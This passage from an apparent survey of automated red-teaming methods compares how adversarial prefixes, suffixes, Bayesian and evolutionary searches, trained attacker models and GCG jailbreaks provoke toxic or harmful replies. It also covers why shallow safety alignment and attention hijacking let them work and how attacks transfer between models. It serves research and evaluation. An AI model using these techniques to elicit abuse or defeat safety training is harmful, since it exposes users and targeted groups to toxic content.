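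Fluency therefore seems to have lowered the attacker's success rate little, if at all. But with 100 conversations per attack, chance alone could move each rate by about eight points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also tried to provoke DialoGPT themselves and succeeded in 10% of cases.

To check that the attack did not merely exploit a classifier's errors, Mehrabi and colleagues let the attacker use only one of the three classifiers. The other two still labelled a comparable share of the replies toxic. The crowdworkers' judgements are even stronger evidence that the replies were toxic.

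UTSC produces text that a person might write, but it finds whole messages and still needs the target model's weights to find the trigger words.

### Searching with scores alone

The method in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) finds a true prefix through queries alone, but the prefix is usually nonsense.

Without a gradient, a program has no direct way to determine which of thousands of tokens to try next. Maus and colleagues have it search among embeddings, where nearby points tend to have similar effects. The embeddings come from a small separate model, so the program doesn't need access to the target model's internals. For a six-token prefix, it chooses six points with 128 coordinates each, replaces each point with the nearest real token, and sends the target the resulting text followed by the user's prompt. It then scores five replies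 and uses the average score to choose the next six points.

Every score comes from real text, which avoids GBDA's problem of turning blends into tokens at the end. However, small moves often have no effect because the nearest token stays the same.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing which points to try next. Square Attack, a method from image research, changes about a tenth of the coordinates at random and keeps the result if the score improves. TuRBO builds a statistical model of the scores so far and searches inside a box around the best point. The box doubles in width after a run of successes and halves after a run of failures.

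Most of their tasks used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, and none concerned toxicity. The search looked for a four-token prefix that would make the prompt "a picture of a mountain", for example, produce a picture of a dog. To keep words related to dogs out of the prefix, the researchers tested each available token by itself and banned any that produced the target class with a probability above about 5%. On this prefix task, TuRBO succeeded for 25% of the narrow image classes and 37% of the broader ones, while Square Attack never succeeded. The same rule for banning tokens would suit a toxicity search, since it would exclude prefixes that work only because they contain a slur or the name of a group.

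Their only text task was to make Vicuna write improbable text. They put the prefix in front of ordinary prompts, such as a request to explain a feature of Python, and measured the perplexity of the replies with GPT-2. The search, limited to 5,000 prefixes, often raised perplexity tenfold.

The examples show that such a search can meet its objective in unintended ways. One prefix came before a request to correct an English sentence, and Vicuna replied with German translations of the sentence. The researchers call these replies nonsensical or irrelevant, but the German is fluent. GPT-2 learned mostly from English, so German text scores as improbable, which satisfies the objective. A search guided by a toxicity score could take a similar shortcut.

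### Choosing which messages to try

Finding a single prefix by testing 5,000 candidates, with five replies each, takes 25,000 replies. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to find many failures with a similar number of queries. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The method searches for whole user messages, starting from a large pool of readable ones.

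The program first sends some messages at random and scores the results from −1 to 1, with anything above 0 counting as offensive. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried message from its similarity to those already tried. For each prediction, the model also gives a margin of uncertainty. The program uses both to calculate the *expected improvement*:

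EI(u) = E[ max( L(u) − L⁺, 0 ) ]

Here L(u) is the unknown value of message u, which is its offensiveness score minus a penalty for resembling earlier successes. L⁺ is a reference value based on the best result so far.

Suppose the reference value is 0.2. The model predicts that message A will score 0.1, with almost no uncertainty, and gives message B an equal chance of scoring 0.6 or −0.6. B has the lower average, but it has a 50% chance of beating the reference value by 0.4, while A has almost no chance of beating it. The expected improvement is therefore about 0 for A and 0.2 for B, so the program tries B. After each batch of results, it updates its predictions.

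A second version also edits the messages. One Gaussian process predicts which message in the pool would become most offensive after a few word replacements, and another chooses the replacements. A language model proposes words that fit the sentence, which helps keep the text readable.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot, using a pool of a million messages written by another language model. Each approach could send 20,000 messages. Choosing randomly from the pool succeeded 0.8% of the time, choosing with the Gaussian process 10.3%, and editing messages 39.1%.

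They also tested the version without editing on GPT-3, with RealToxicityPrompts as the pool and a limit of 10,000 queries. Perspective API labelled 34.1% of the results toxic when prompts were chosen at random and 50.6% when the search chose them. Choosing the prompts with the highest toxicity scores gave only 24.0%. Toxic prompts usually lead to toxic continuations, but evidently not reliably enough to replace a search that learns from the replies.

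### Training a model to write the prompts

Searches of this kind start again for each new set of prompts. A tester can instead train a second language model as an attacker, and generating each new prompt then takes very little compute. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The attacker generates a prompt, the target continues it, a classifier scores the result, and training makes high-scoring prompts more probable.

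Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained a version of GPT-2 to attack the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-xl. Because they wanted to start without a ready-made definition of failure, they sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl, labelled examples of its output, and trained five classifiers on those labels. They used the classifiers' scores as the attacker's reward. In the toxicity experiment, an existing toxicity classifier provided the labels instead of humans.

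The stand-in classifier found less than 1% of GPT-2-xl's unprompted text toxic. With prompts from the trained attackers, the average over two training runs rose to 31%. A probability of only 0.1 was enough for text to count as toxic, so the 31% is not comparable with rates that use a threshold of 0.5. The classifier that measured success had also labelled the training data for the five classifiers used in the reward, so it is a weaker check than a human reader would be.

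The attackers learned to write about women, gay people and the police, subjects that attract abuse online. Ordinary sentences on the same subjects would therefore have been a better baseline than unprompted text, much as the bare group name was for the GPT-2 trigger. Many of the prompts were also clumsy, repeating the same phrase several times.

The reward included a second term, for diversity, which was higher when the prompts in a batch were far apart in the target's embeddings. Without this term, the attacker learned to write almost nothing but "would" and "you", and none of the resulting text was toxic. Researchers call this *mode collapse*, in which the attacker settles on one kind of output and stops exploring. Toxic replies are so rare at the start of training that an attacker may never find the prompts that earn a high reward.

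The classifier's score requires only the target's replies, but the diversity term used the target's embeddings, so the toxicity test needed more than queries. In a separate experiment on false statements by a GPT-3 model, the researchers had no access to the model's internals, so they took the embeddings from another model. The same substitution should work for toxicity.

### Rewarding likely prompts

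*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also trained an attacker, but to find prompts that could arise in normal use. The idea comes from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use in aviation and self-driving cars to look for likely failures, because they learn more from a likely failure, such as a crash on a wet road, than from one that is merely possible.

Each test starts with a harmless Reddit comment. The attacker adds some text, the target continues it, and they take three turns each. The attacker's reward for a turn is

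α × toxicity of the reply + ζ × toxicity of the prompt and reply together + γ × log p(prompt | conversation) / length of the prompt

The last term is the average log probability the target assigns to the attacker's tokens, so it is high when the prompt has low perplexity. The weights α, ζ and γ set the balance between the terms.

During training, the attacker writes two versions of each turn, and the target replies to both. The program then makes the version with the higher reward more probable. Because toxic replies are rare at first, the program sometimes uses a sentence from RealToxicityPrompts and treats its real second half as better than whatever the attacker wrote.

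The table gives results with GPT-2 as the target, including two versions of ASTPrompter with part of the reward removed. A text counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5. The perplexities come from the average log perplexity.

| Source of the prompts | Toxic replies | Prompt and reply toxic together | Prompt perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without attack training | 2.7% | 4.1% | 22 |
| Human-written attacks | 4.3% | 11.5% | 85 |
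| GPT-2 trained on RealToxicityPrompts | 11.4% | 26.8% | 57 |
| ASTPrompter | 33.3% | 85.9% | 22 |
| ASTPrompter, no perplexity reward | 74.9% | 93.4% | 53 |
| ASTPrompter, no reward for prompt and reply together | 4.5% | 9.0% | 16 |

ASTPrompter made toxic replies about 12 times as common as the untrained attacker did, at almost the same perplexity. Removing the perplexity reward more than doubled the toxicity but made the prompts less probable, so keeping prompts fluent makes the attack somewhat less successful. Hardy and colleagues found a similar trade-off on another model, TinyLlama, when they varied the weight γ.

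Results differed widely between targets. When Hardy and colleagues trained an attacker against TinyLlama, 88.8% of TinyLlama's replies were toxic, compared with 2.9% with an untrained attacker. Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose developers had filtered its training data, training the attacker raised the rate only from 2.2% to 8.0%. Llama 3.1's toxic replies tended to be implicit, such as stereotypes and misinformation, with few open insults. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some differences may be due to chance.

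Low perplexity means that the target model might well have generated the prompt. Low-perplexity prompts are therefore relevant to long passages of generated text, where the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. They are weaker evidence about users, who may write things to which a language model assigns low probability. Computing the reward also requires the target's token probabilities. Hardy and colleagues describe some of their attacks as black-box, meaning that they tested the attacker on a model it had not trained against.

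### Rewriting prompts over generations

An evolutionary search changes a prompt, keeps the changes that raise the toxicity score, and repeats. It needs neither probabilities nor a training phase. EvoTox, the tool in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, does this with whole prompts. It starts with a question that might lead to a harmful answer, such as how to use number theory to get past a firewall.

1. A second language model, the prompt generator, rewrites the current question in five ways. It aims for answers that are racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or toxic in general.
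2. The target answers each version.
3. Perspective API scores every answer in six categories, and the highest category score becomes the score of the question.
4. If the best of the five scores at least as high as the current question, it replaces it. Otherwise the current question stays.

Suppose the current question scores 0.12 and the rewrites score 0.08, 0.21, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.11. The second rewrite scores highest, so it becomes the new question. If the best rewrite in the next round scores only 0.19, the search keeps the question that scored 0.21 and rewrites it again. Ten rounds of five rewrites take 50 queries, and by then the scores had usually stopped rising.

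The researchers tried giving the prompt generator the current score. They also tried halving any score above 0.35, so that the search would move on from a good prompt to a different one. A prompt scoring 0.40 would then count as 0.20 and lose to one scoring 0.30. On average, neither change made a significant difference, although both sometimes led to higher peak scores. Showing the generator a history of earlier attempts made the results worse, perhaps because the longer input distracted it. A generator without safety training worked better than an aligned one.

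The EvoTox experiments covered Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, with each test session repeated 100 times. A random session with the standard version of EvoTox reaches a higher toxicity score than a random session with known jailbreak prompts about 98% of the time on Llama 3, 92% on Mistral and 90% on Vicuna. It also scores higher than randomly chosen harmful questions almost every time.

These percentages measure how consistently EvoTox wins, not how toxic the answers are. The search levelled off at an average score of about 0.35, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The comparison also favours EvoTox, because jailbreak prompts usually aim to get a forbidden answer rather than a toxic one, and polite hacking instructions may score low on Perspective API. But psychologists and psychotherapists who read the answers also found EvoTox's more toxic than those from the rival methods. Human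 raters judged its prompts more fluent than the jailbreaks.

EvoTox's winning scores are probably somewhat too high, as with the best flat-Earth triggers, because it picks the highest-scoring of many randomly sampled answers. Scoring several new answers to each winning prompt would give a fairer estimate.

The word swaps, paraphrases and translations in ToxSearch can leave a prompt's meaning almost unchanged, whereas EvoTox uses an explicit instruction to write a more hostile question.

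### Fluent prompts are often hostile

Readable prompts avoid the perplexity filter, but many are themselves offensive. In experiments by Mehrabi and colleagues, the messages sent by UTSC-1 had an average Perspective API score of 0.61, and the replies averaged 0.21. Another variant, which always sent the least toxic of its ten candidate messages, was the weakest attack. Its messages averaged 0.10 and the replies 0.11, but one reply scored 0.64, so a mild message can occasionally get a toxic answer.

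ASTPrompter shows the same pattern more clearly. The prompt and reply together were toxic in 85.9% of cases, but the reply alone was toxic in 33.3%, so the attacker's text must have supplied much of the toxicity in at least half of all cases. When Hardy and colleagues removed the reward for the combined toxicity of prompt and reply, toxic replies fell to 4.5%, close to the untrained rate. They suggest that an attacker that isn't rewarded for toxic prompts rarely finds the ones that work.

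Offensive prompts can be useful in testing, because people do insult chatbots and a developer may want the chatbot to stay polite. But a simple toxicity filter on the input would block many of these prompts, and an abusive reply to an abusive message reveals less about the model than an abusive reply to a harmless one.

Lee and colleagues also tested the harder case, in which the message itself must be inoffensive. In their main experiment, the classifier had scored each message together with its reply, so an offensive message could help produce a "success". They then removed every message flagged as offensive from the pool and rejected edits that were flagged. The success rate of their best version fell from 41.2% to 15.6%, which was still about 26 times the 0.6% rate for random choice from the filtered pool. This is some of the best evidence that queries alone can find harmless-looking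 messages that provoke offensive replies, although the classifier may have missed some offensive messages.

### Access, cost and diversity

The methods differ as much in what they find as in how well they work. In the table, "queries alone" means the search uses nothing from the target model except its replies.

| Method | What it finds | Access to the target | Reads like ordinary text? | How it encourages diversity |
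|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and colleagues, UAT-LM | Prefix | Weights | Partly | No specific step |
| Mehrabi and colleagues, UTSC | Whole message | Weights, for the trigger words | Yes | Several trigger words |
| Maus and colleagues | Prefix or whole prompt; not tested for toxicity | Queries alone | No | No specific step |
| Lee and colleagues | Whole message | Queries alone | Mostly | Penalty for similar wording |
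| Casper and colleagues | Whole prompt | Replies and embeddings | Partly | Reward for distant embeddings |
| Hardy and colleagues | Whole prompt | Replies and token probabilities | Yes | No specific step |
| *How Toxic Can You Get?* | Whole prompt | Queries alone | Yes | Five styles of rewrite; lower scores for good prompts |

Query counts are hard to compare because the methods produce different things. EvoTox spends 50 queries on one prompt. The editing search of Lee and colleagues averaged fewer than three queries per success on BlenderBot, but only because it spread its early queries over thousands of later successes. A tester who wanted one or two prompts would benefit less from it. A trained attacker needs many replies from the target during training but then produces new prompts with almost no further queries, so it suits a developer who owns the target better than an outsider who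 pays for each query.

Diversity matters because many variations on one insult reveal only one weakness. Lee and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which compares each successful message with the others and rises as they share more words and word pairs. In one pool, choosing the most offensive messages raised the success rate from 4.2% to 41.5%, but also raised Self-BLEU from 47 to 52, so the successful messages were more alike. Their editing search reached a success rate of 70.8% with a Self-BLEU of 46. A search that penalises repetition can therefore find more toxicity without losing variety. But Self-BLEU compares only wording, so two messages that make the same hostile point in different words can still count as diverse.

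None of these experiments used queries alone to find a fluent prefix that triggers toxic text across many inputs, but most of the methods needed to do so exist. Maus and colleagues' search could use a toxicity score instead of perplexity, average it over several user prompts, and add a penalty for improbable prefixes. This would be difficult with an aligned model, because nearly all its replies might score close to zero. Maus and colleagues warn that their method needs a score that changes gradually, since a nearly constant score can't guide the search.

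## Why do these prefixes work, and does it matter that they come first?

An adversarial prefix is at a disadvantage because the user's question and the marker that opens the chatbot's turn separate it from the reply. Carlini and colleagues measured how much this matters by letting two attack programs insert up to 30 tokens before or after the question in harmless conversations from a public dataset. The programs tried to make the model write a particular toxic word or phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA replaces tokens one at a time, and GBDA optimises blends of tokens. The researchers tested both programs on GPT-2; Meta's LLaMA, which they describe as trained to chat but not aligned; and Vicuna, an aligned version of LLaMA.

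| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after it | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Both programs succeeded less often on every model when their text came before the question, but the gap varied widely. ARCA's success rate was 59 points lower in that position on LLaMA and two points lower on Vicuna, which is within the margin of error. ARCA hardly ever succeeded on Vicuna in either position, so the small gap there doesn't show that position is unimportant for aligned models.

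### Why control at a distance is harder

The text between the prefix and the reply also affects the reply. A question about poaching an egg, followed by the marker for the chatbot's turn, makes an answer about simmering water very likely and a slur very unlikely, and a prefix has to overcome that. Carlini and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the marker in particular. When Jones and colleagues first tested ARCA, the output came directly after the prompt, so the attacker controlled the last tokens the model read.

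The architecture of these models also treats prefixes and suffixes differently. The models are all transformers, a type of neural network that builds an internal representation of each token. That representation can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The representation of a suffix can therefore depend on the question before it, while the representation of a prefix is the same whatever question follows. The advantage of a prefix is that every token of the question can draw on it, so it can change how the model represents the question itself.

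### Prefixes and suffixes under a stronger search

*Beyond Suffixes* compares the two positions using GCG, a later and stronger search for strings that make the model open its reply with agreement, such as "Sure, here is". The researchers optimised strings as prefixes and as suffixes for 100 harmful requests on five chat models, then tested each string in both positions. GPT-4 judged whether the model had complied, so these figures do not measure toxicity. The last two columns count a success if the string worked in either position.

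| Model | Prefix | Suffix | Prefix string, either position | Suffix string, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 40% | 36% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 91% | 99% | 97% |

Neither position works better on every model. With only 100 requests, chance could easily explain the gaps on DeepSeek and Llama 2, and perhaps the one on Vicuna. The suffix's lead on Mistral is too large to be chance, and the prefix's lead on Qwen2.5 probably is too. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried every insertion point in 50 requests to Llama 2 and found that the best one varied between requests and was never the end.

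*Beyond Suffixes* concludes that tests with a fixed position underestimate the risk. This is true, but part of the rise in the last two columns comes from counting two attempts instead of one, which can never lower the success rate. If each attempt independently worked half the time, at least one would succeed 75% of the time even if position had no effect. A fairer comparison would also let the attacker who uses only one position try a second string.

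On Vicuna, the prefixes failed on 17 requests, but the same strings worked on 16 of those when moved to the end. On Qwen2.5, moving them to the end worked on only one of 40 failures. So a string made for the front can work very well at the end, but this depends on the model.

Vicuna's 83% is also far above the 6% that ARCA achieved with text placed before the question. The goals differed, and it is easier to make a model agree to a request than produce an exact toxic word. But GCG suffixes could make Vicuna produce most of the exact harmful strings that Zou and colleagues tried, so weak search methods probably explain much of the earlier failure. Neither comparison of positions tested whether GCG text placed before a question can trigger exact toxic words.

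### Imitating hostile text

For a base model, the simplest explanation is that the prefix resembles the kind of web text that abuse tends to follow.

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, tested which parts of the racist GPT-2 trigger mattered. They deleted its tokens from the left and generated ten sentences from each shortened version. Racist output became rarer as they deleted more tokens, and the group name at the end did not trigger it on its own.

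They also tried the trigger's four words in all 24 possible orders. The trigger produced coherent racist text in five of the six orders that put the group name last, but in only one of the other 18. The order of the other three words seems to have mattered little, although reordering words can also change how they split into tokens.

Finally, they replaced the group name. The trigger still worked with other groups, as Wallace and colleagues had found, and with nationalities, which did not appear in the texts used to find it. Only five of 100 random English words led to problematic output.

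These results fit the imitation explanation well. The last word supplies a subject, and the nonsense before it makes hostile writing about that subject more likely. If the trigger had worked only by matching the wording of its target texts, it should have failed when the last word was a nationality. However, all this evidence comes from one trigger and small samples that the researchers judged by hand.

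### Do triggers lie near toxic text?

Subhash and colleagues propose a geometric version of the same idea. A string that looks like nonsense to a person may have almost the same internal representation as a meaningful hostile sentence, in which case the model would continue both in the same way.

To test this, they put together ten groups of sentences. The first contained the trigger and three copies of it with a different group name. The second contained the racist texts used to find the trigger, and the third contained racist texts that weren't used in the search. ChatGPT wrote the other seven, which included random sentences, positive sentences about several racial and religious groups, and sentences about climate change.

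They ran each sentence through GPT-2, took the embedding of each token from the last layer, and averaged these to get one list of 768 numbers per sentence. They then compressed the lists with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar items close together, and measured the distances between groups. The triggers were closest, on average, to the two groups of racist text. This held for several distance measures and for compressed lists of three to 250 numbers.

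The result is suggestive, but it has several weaknesses. UMAP can distort distances, and the researchers chose it over two other methods because it gave the most useful picture. They warn that compression may give an incomplete view. The four triggers are nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one example. The comparison also uses GPT-2's last layer, from which the model predicts the next token, so two texts may be close there simply because similar words are likely to follow them. In that case, their closeness would reflect the fact that the trigger works without explaining why.

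Two other triggers fit less well. Heidenreich and Williams made one to produce flat-Earth claims, and the researchers made the other to produce anti-vaccination claims. Both were close to their target texts, but also to sentences that took the opposite side. Their output was also mixed, with some of it supporting vaccination or rejecting a flat Earth. Distance therefore seems to reflect a trigger's subject better than the opinion it was meant to produce, which matches what Heidenreich and Williams found when they tried to steer the opinions in GPT-2's output.

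A better test would use many triggers for the same topic and check whether those closest to the target texts work best. The flat-Earth triggers that Heidenreich and Williams made would suit this test because their success rates varied widely.

### Why a toxic opening continues

A prefix that imitates hostile text often fails on an aligned model, because the model has learned to refuse or answer politely. Attackers therefore usually look for a prefix that makes the model start its reply with specific words, and rely on the model to continue from there. This also saves computation, because a program can check the probability of a short opening in one forward pass, but to score a whole reply, it must first generate it token by token.

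The text a model generates becomes part of its input, so a toxic opening works much like a toxic prompt. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured this effect in two base models, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They took 256 harmful requests, each with one harmful answer and one refusal, and recorded the probability the model gave to each successive token of the answer. For both harmful answers and refusals, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and levelled off at roughly 0.5, which is high for open-ended text, where many different words could come next. This suggests that the models tended to continue whichever kind of answer had begun.

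Safety training often leaves this tendency in place. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 2-7B and Gemma 7B. At each position in a harmful answer, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ over tokens v of p_aligned(v) × log[ p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) ]

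The divergence between the aligned model and the base model is zero when their predictions are identical. It was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards, so after a few words the aligned model's predictions were close to the base model's. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*.

An example shows why such a model can look safe. Suppose an abusive reply begins with a word that has a probability of 0.2, and the rest has a probability of 0.5 after that word. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.1. If training lowers only the first word's probability, to 0.0002, the whole reply becomes a thousand times less likely. But if a prefix makes the first word likely again, the rest still follows with a probability of 0.5.

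Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the first words of the model's reply themselves. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests when it wrote the whole reply itself. The rate fell to 2.1% when the reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The aligned version almost never gave harmful answers on its own. It did so 42% of the time when its reply started with five tokens of a harmful answer and 57% of the time when it started with 40, so most of the effect came from the first five tokens.

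The researchers supplied the opening of the response, whereas a prefix has to make the model produce it, so these percentages are not success rates for prefixes. The percentages show how much an attacker gains by getting past the first few words, and why searches that optimise only a short opening can work so well. Because the figures concern harmful requests, they are indirect evidence about insults and slurs.

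### Why safety training stays near the surface

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives a model little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

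Lyu and colleagues add a mathematical reason. When a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to that token's raw score has size 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 when p is 0.01 to 0.01 when p is 0.99. A base model that has already written "I cannot" can already predict the rest of a refusal well, so training on the later words changes it little. They prove that if those words all have probabilities close to 1, training will leave the later predictions nearly unchanged.

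The proof describes an idealised case. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient is still half its maximum size, so the measured values suggest a weaker effect than the theorem does. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a further reason: early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive training signals from many parts of the answer.

If shallow training makes these attacks possible, deeper training should weaken them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The rate of harmful answers after a five-token opening fell from 42% to 3%. The success rate of GCG suffixes also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. GCG suffixes still worked fairly often, so either the new training did not go deep enough or the suffixes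 do more than produce an opening.

Lyu and colleagues put a 25-token harmful passage at the start of a similarly trained model's reply, and the model went on to produce harmful text 4% of the time. When they put the passage partway through a refusal, the rate was 18%. The model had become better at recovering from a harmful opening, but it was still more likely to continue harmful text that appeared later.

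Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 25-token harmful opening cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% on a range of models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers also inserted the marker for the chatbot's turn into the middle of harmful answers. A simple classifier using the model's internal representation of that marker could separate harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy on most of the models tested. The models therefore contained the information needed to stop, but it did not reliably affect the next word.

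Shallowness may be a product of common training methods, though. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but its method moves most of the change to an assessment that the model writes before its reply. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model that reasons before it answers, and reports a large divergence from the base model throughout the reasoning and the answer. This divergence shows that training changed the later predictions, but it doesn't show that the model would resist an adversarial prefix.

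### Does the string draw attention away from the request?

Another explanation concerns *attention*, the mechanism a transformer uses to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and a higher weight lets more information through. An adversarial string might work by taking so much of the weight that little information about the harmful request reaches the reply.

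The best evidence for this comes from suffixes. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2, a small Google model. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking the path to the marker just before the reply made the attacks fail almost every time, while blocking other paths did so only occasionally. They also copied the marker's attention output from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

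They then calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the marker's last token. The contributions add up to 1, so the more the suffix contributes, the less the rest of the prompt does. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other suffixes, including jailbreaks written by people. In some layers, they accounted for nearly all of the output, leaving almost no share for the request. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to contribute more, but the correlation was moderate (0.55), so other factors must matter too.

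These experiments also show that a suffix does more than make the model begin its answer by agreeing. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the agreeing opening themselves, a GCG suffix still made harmful answers more likely than a meaningless suffix did. Blocking the path from the suffix to the marker still defeated most of these attacks. The suffix's additional effect may be why the deeper training by Qi and colleagues stopped only some of the GCG suffixes.

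The simple form of the explanation, in which the string has to outweigh the request while the model writes its reply, does not hold for prefixes. For successful attacks, *Beyond Suffixes* measures how much the words of the reply attend, on average, to the request and to the adversarial string. With a suffix, the later layers attended more to the string. With a prefix, most layers attended more to the request. Earlier layers gave the prefix more weight than later ones did, though this did not account for every case.

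The idea that a prefix draws attention away from a request also can't explain the racist GPT-2 trigger, because Wallace and colleagues generated their 100 test texts from the trigger alone, with no request. When Subhash and colleagues gave this trigger to OPT-350M, another text generator, they noticed that the model gave the last token, the group name, a high weight when processing that same token. This fits their other evidence that the last word matters. Distraction may help an attacker get past a refusal, but a base model has no refusals to get past, and imitation of hostile text explains its behaviour better.

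A prefix could still act indirectly, with attention carrying its influence through the question. The question's tokens can attend to the prefix, so the prefix could change their representations in the early layers. Later layers could then attend mostly to the question and still be influenced by the prefix. Blocking attention from the question to the prefix would test this. Ben-Tov and colleagues could not run this test on their suffixes, because a question's tokens cannot attend to text that comes after them. *Beyond Suffixes* measures attention but does not block it.

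## Does a prefix found on one model work on another?

Companies usually keep the weights of their leading chatbots private, but an attacker can run a gradient search on an open model and try the resulting prefix on a closed one. If the prefix still works, it *transfers*. Wallace and colleagues point out that transfer makes attacks much easier, because an attacker can find a prefix on their own model, trained on similar data. Transfer would also save testers work, since they could search once and reuse the prefixes on every new model.

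A tester who reuses prefixes found on one model needs to know how much less effective they are on others. If they are much less effective, the original model will look worse than the others, even if all the models are equally prone to toxic text.

### From one base model to another

In its first transfer test, the racist GPT-2 trigger worked almost as well on a larger model as on the one where Wallace and colleagues found it. On the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, 58% of the texts were explicitly racist, compared with 63% on the smaller version, and the larger model's texts were more fluent. With about 100 texts per model, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. But the two models are closely related, since OpenAI trained both on the same web pages and both split text into the same tokens.

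The unchanged trigger also led Meta's OPT-350M to produce racist and offensive text. Subhash and colleagues, who examined attention weights on this model, report no success rate, so the trigger may have been less effective than on the original model.

Wallace and colleagues measured transfer in more detail on question-answering models, where they put a trigger before a paragraph to make the model answer with a chosen phrase. For "who" questions, the trigger succeeded 48% of the time on BiDAF, the model used in the search. It succeeded 22% of the time on a model with a different architecture, 15% on a version of BiDAF that reads words letter by letter, and 4% on a version with different embeddings. The search had partly *overfitted*, meaning that the trigger relied in part on quirks of BiDAF that the other models didn't share.

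Searching on two copies of BiDAF at once, trained from different random starting points, improved transfer in seven of nine cases across "who", "when" and "where" questions. The new "who" trigger was weaker on BiDAF, at 34%, but its success rates on the other three models rose to 29%, 34% and 7%. Shortening a trigger could also help. Removing any token made triggers less effective on BiDAF, but on the version with different embeddings, a shortened "why" trigger succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the full one. The researchers chose which tokens to remove by querying that model, so an attacker would need access to the target's answers to do the same.

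### The claim of universal transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested transfer by running GCG on several open models at once, mainly versions of Vicuna, and trying the resulting suffixes on commercial chatbots. The suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. These figures measure compliance with harmful requests, and the companies have since replaced these models.

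The figures also tend to overstate how well the attacks transfer. "Up to" refers to the best result, not the average. Zou and colleagues counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as a success, so even an irrelevant answer could count.

### Thirteen open models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) disputes the claim and tests transfer on 13 open models. Its triggers are 20-token suffixes found with GCG. The researchers ran three searches for each model or group of models, each using 25 harmful requests and limited to 24 hours. They used Llama Guard, an open classifier for harmful text, to judge the replies.

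Their measure was the share of harmful replies with the suffix minus the share without it, with negative results counted as zero. The subtraction matters because some models comply without any attack. Koala-7B, for example, gave harmful replies to 32% of the requests in one test set without a suffix, so a suffix with a raw success rate of 40% would have added only eight points.

Meade and colleagues first repeated the search on the three groups of source models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues. Suffixes from two of the groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those found on Vicuna alone had some effect on Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

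Unlike MPT and Guanaco, these three models had gone through preference training, which includes methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers next ran the search on six preference-trained models, individually and in pairs, but the resulting suffixes did not transfer consistently either. Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

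Suffixes found on the larger Llama 2 failed on the smaller one, but this is weak evidence about transfer because two of the three never produced a harmful reply even on the larger model, where the average increase was only four points. The failure in the other direction is more informative because suffixes found on the smaller model did work on that model. In a separate check that judged success by refusal phrases, they succeeded there 50% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 85% of the time.

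Meade and colleagues claim that GCG rarely finds a suffix that transfers to a preference-trained model, not that no such suffix can exist. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They are cautious about both results because OpenAI may have patched its models or filtered their input.

Their results are therefore compatible with those of Zou and colleagues. An average over three runs estimates how well a typical search does, while "up to 84%" describes a very successful one. The higher figure matters more to an attacker who can test candidate prefixes on the target model.

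### Preference training and fine-tuning

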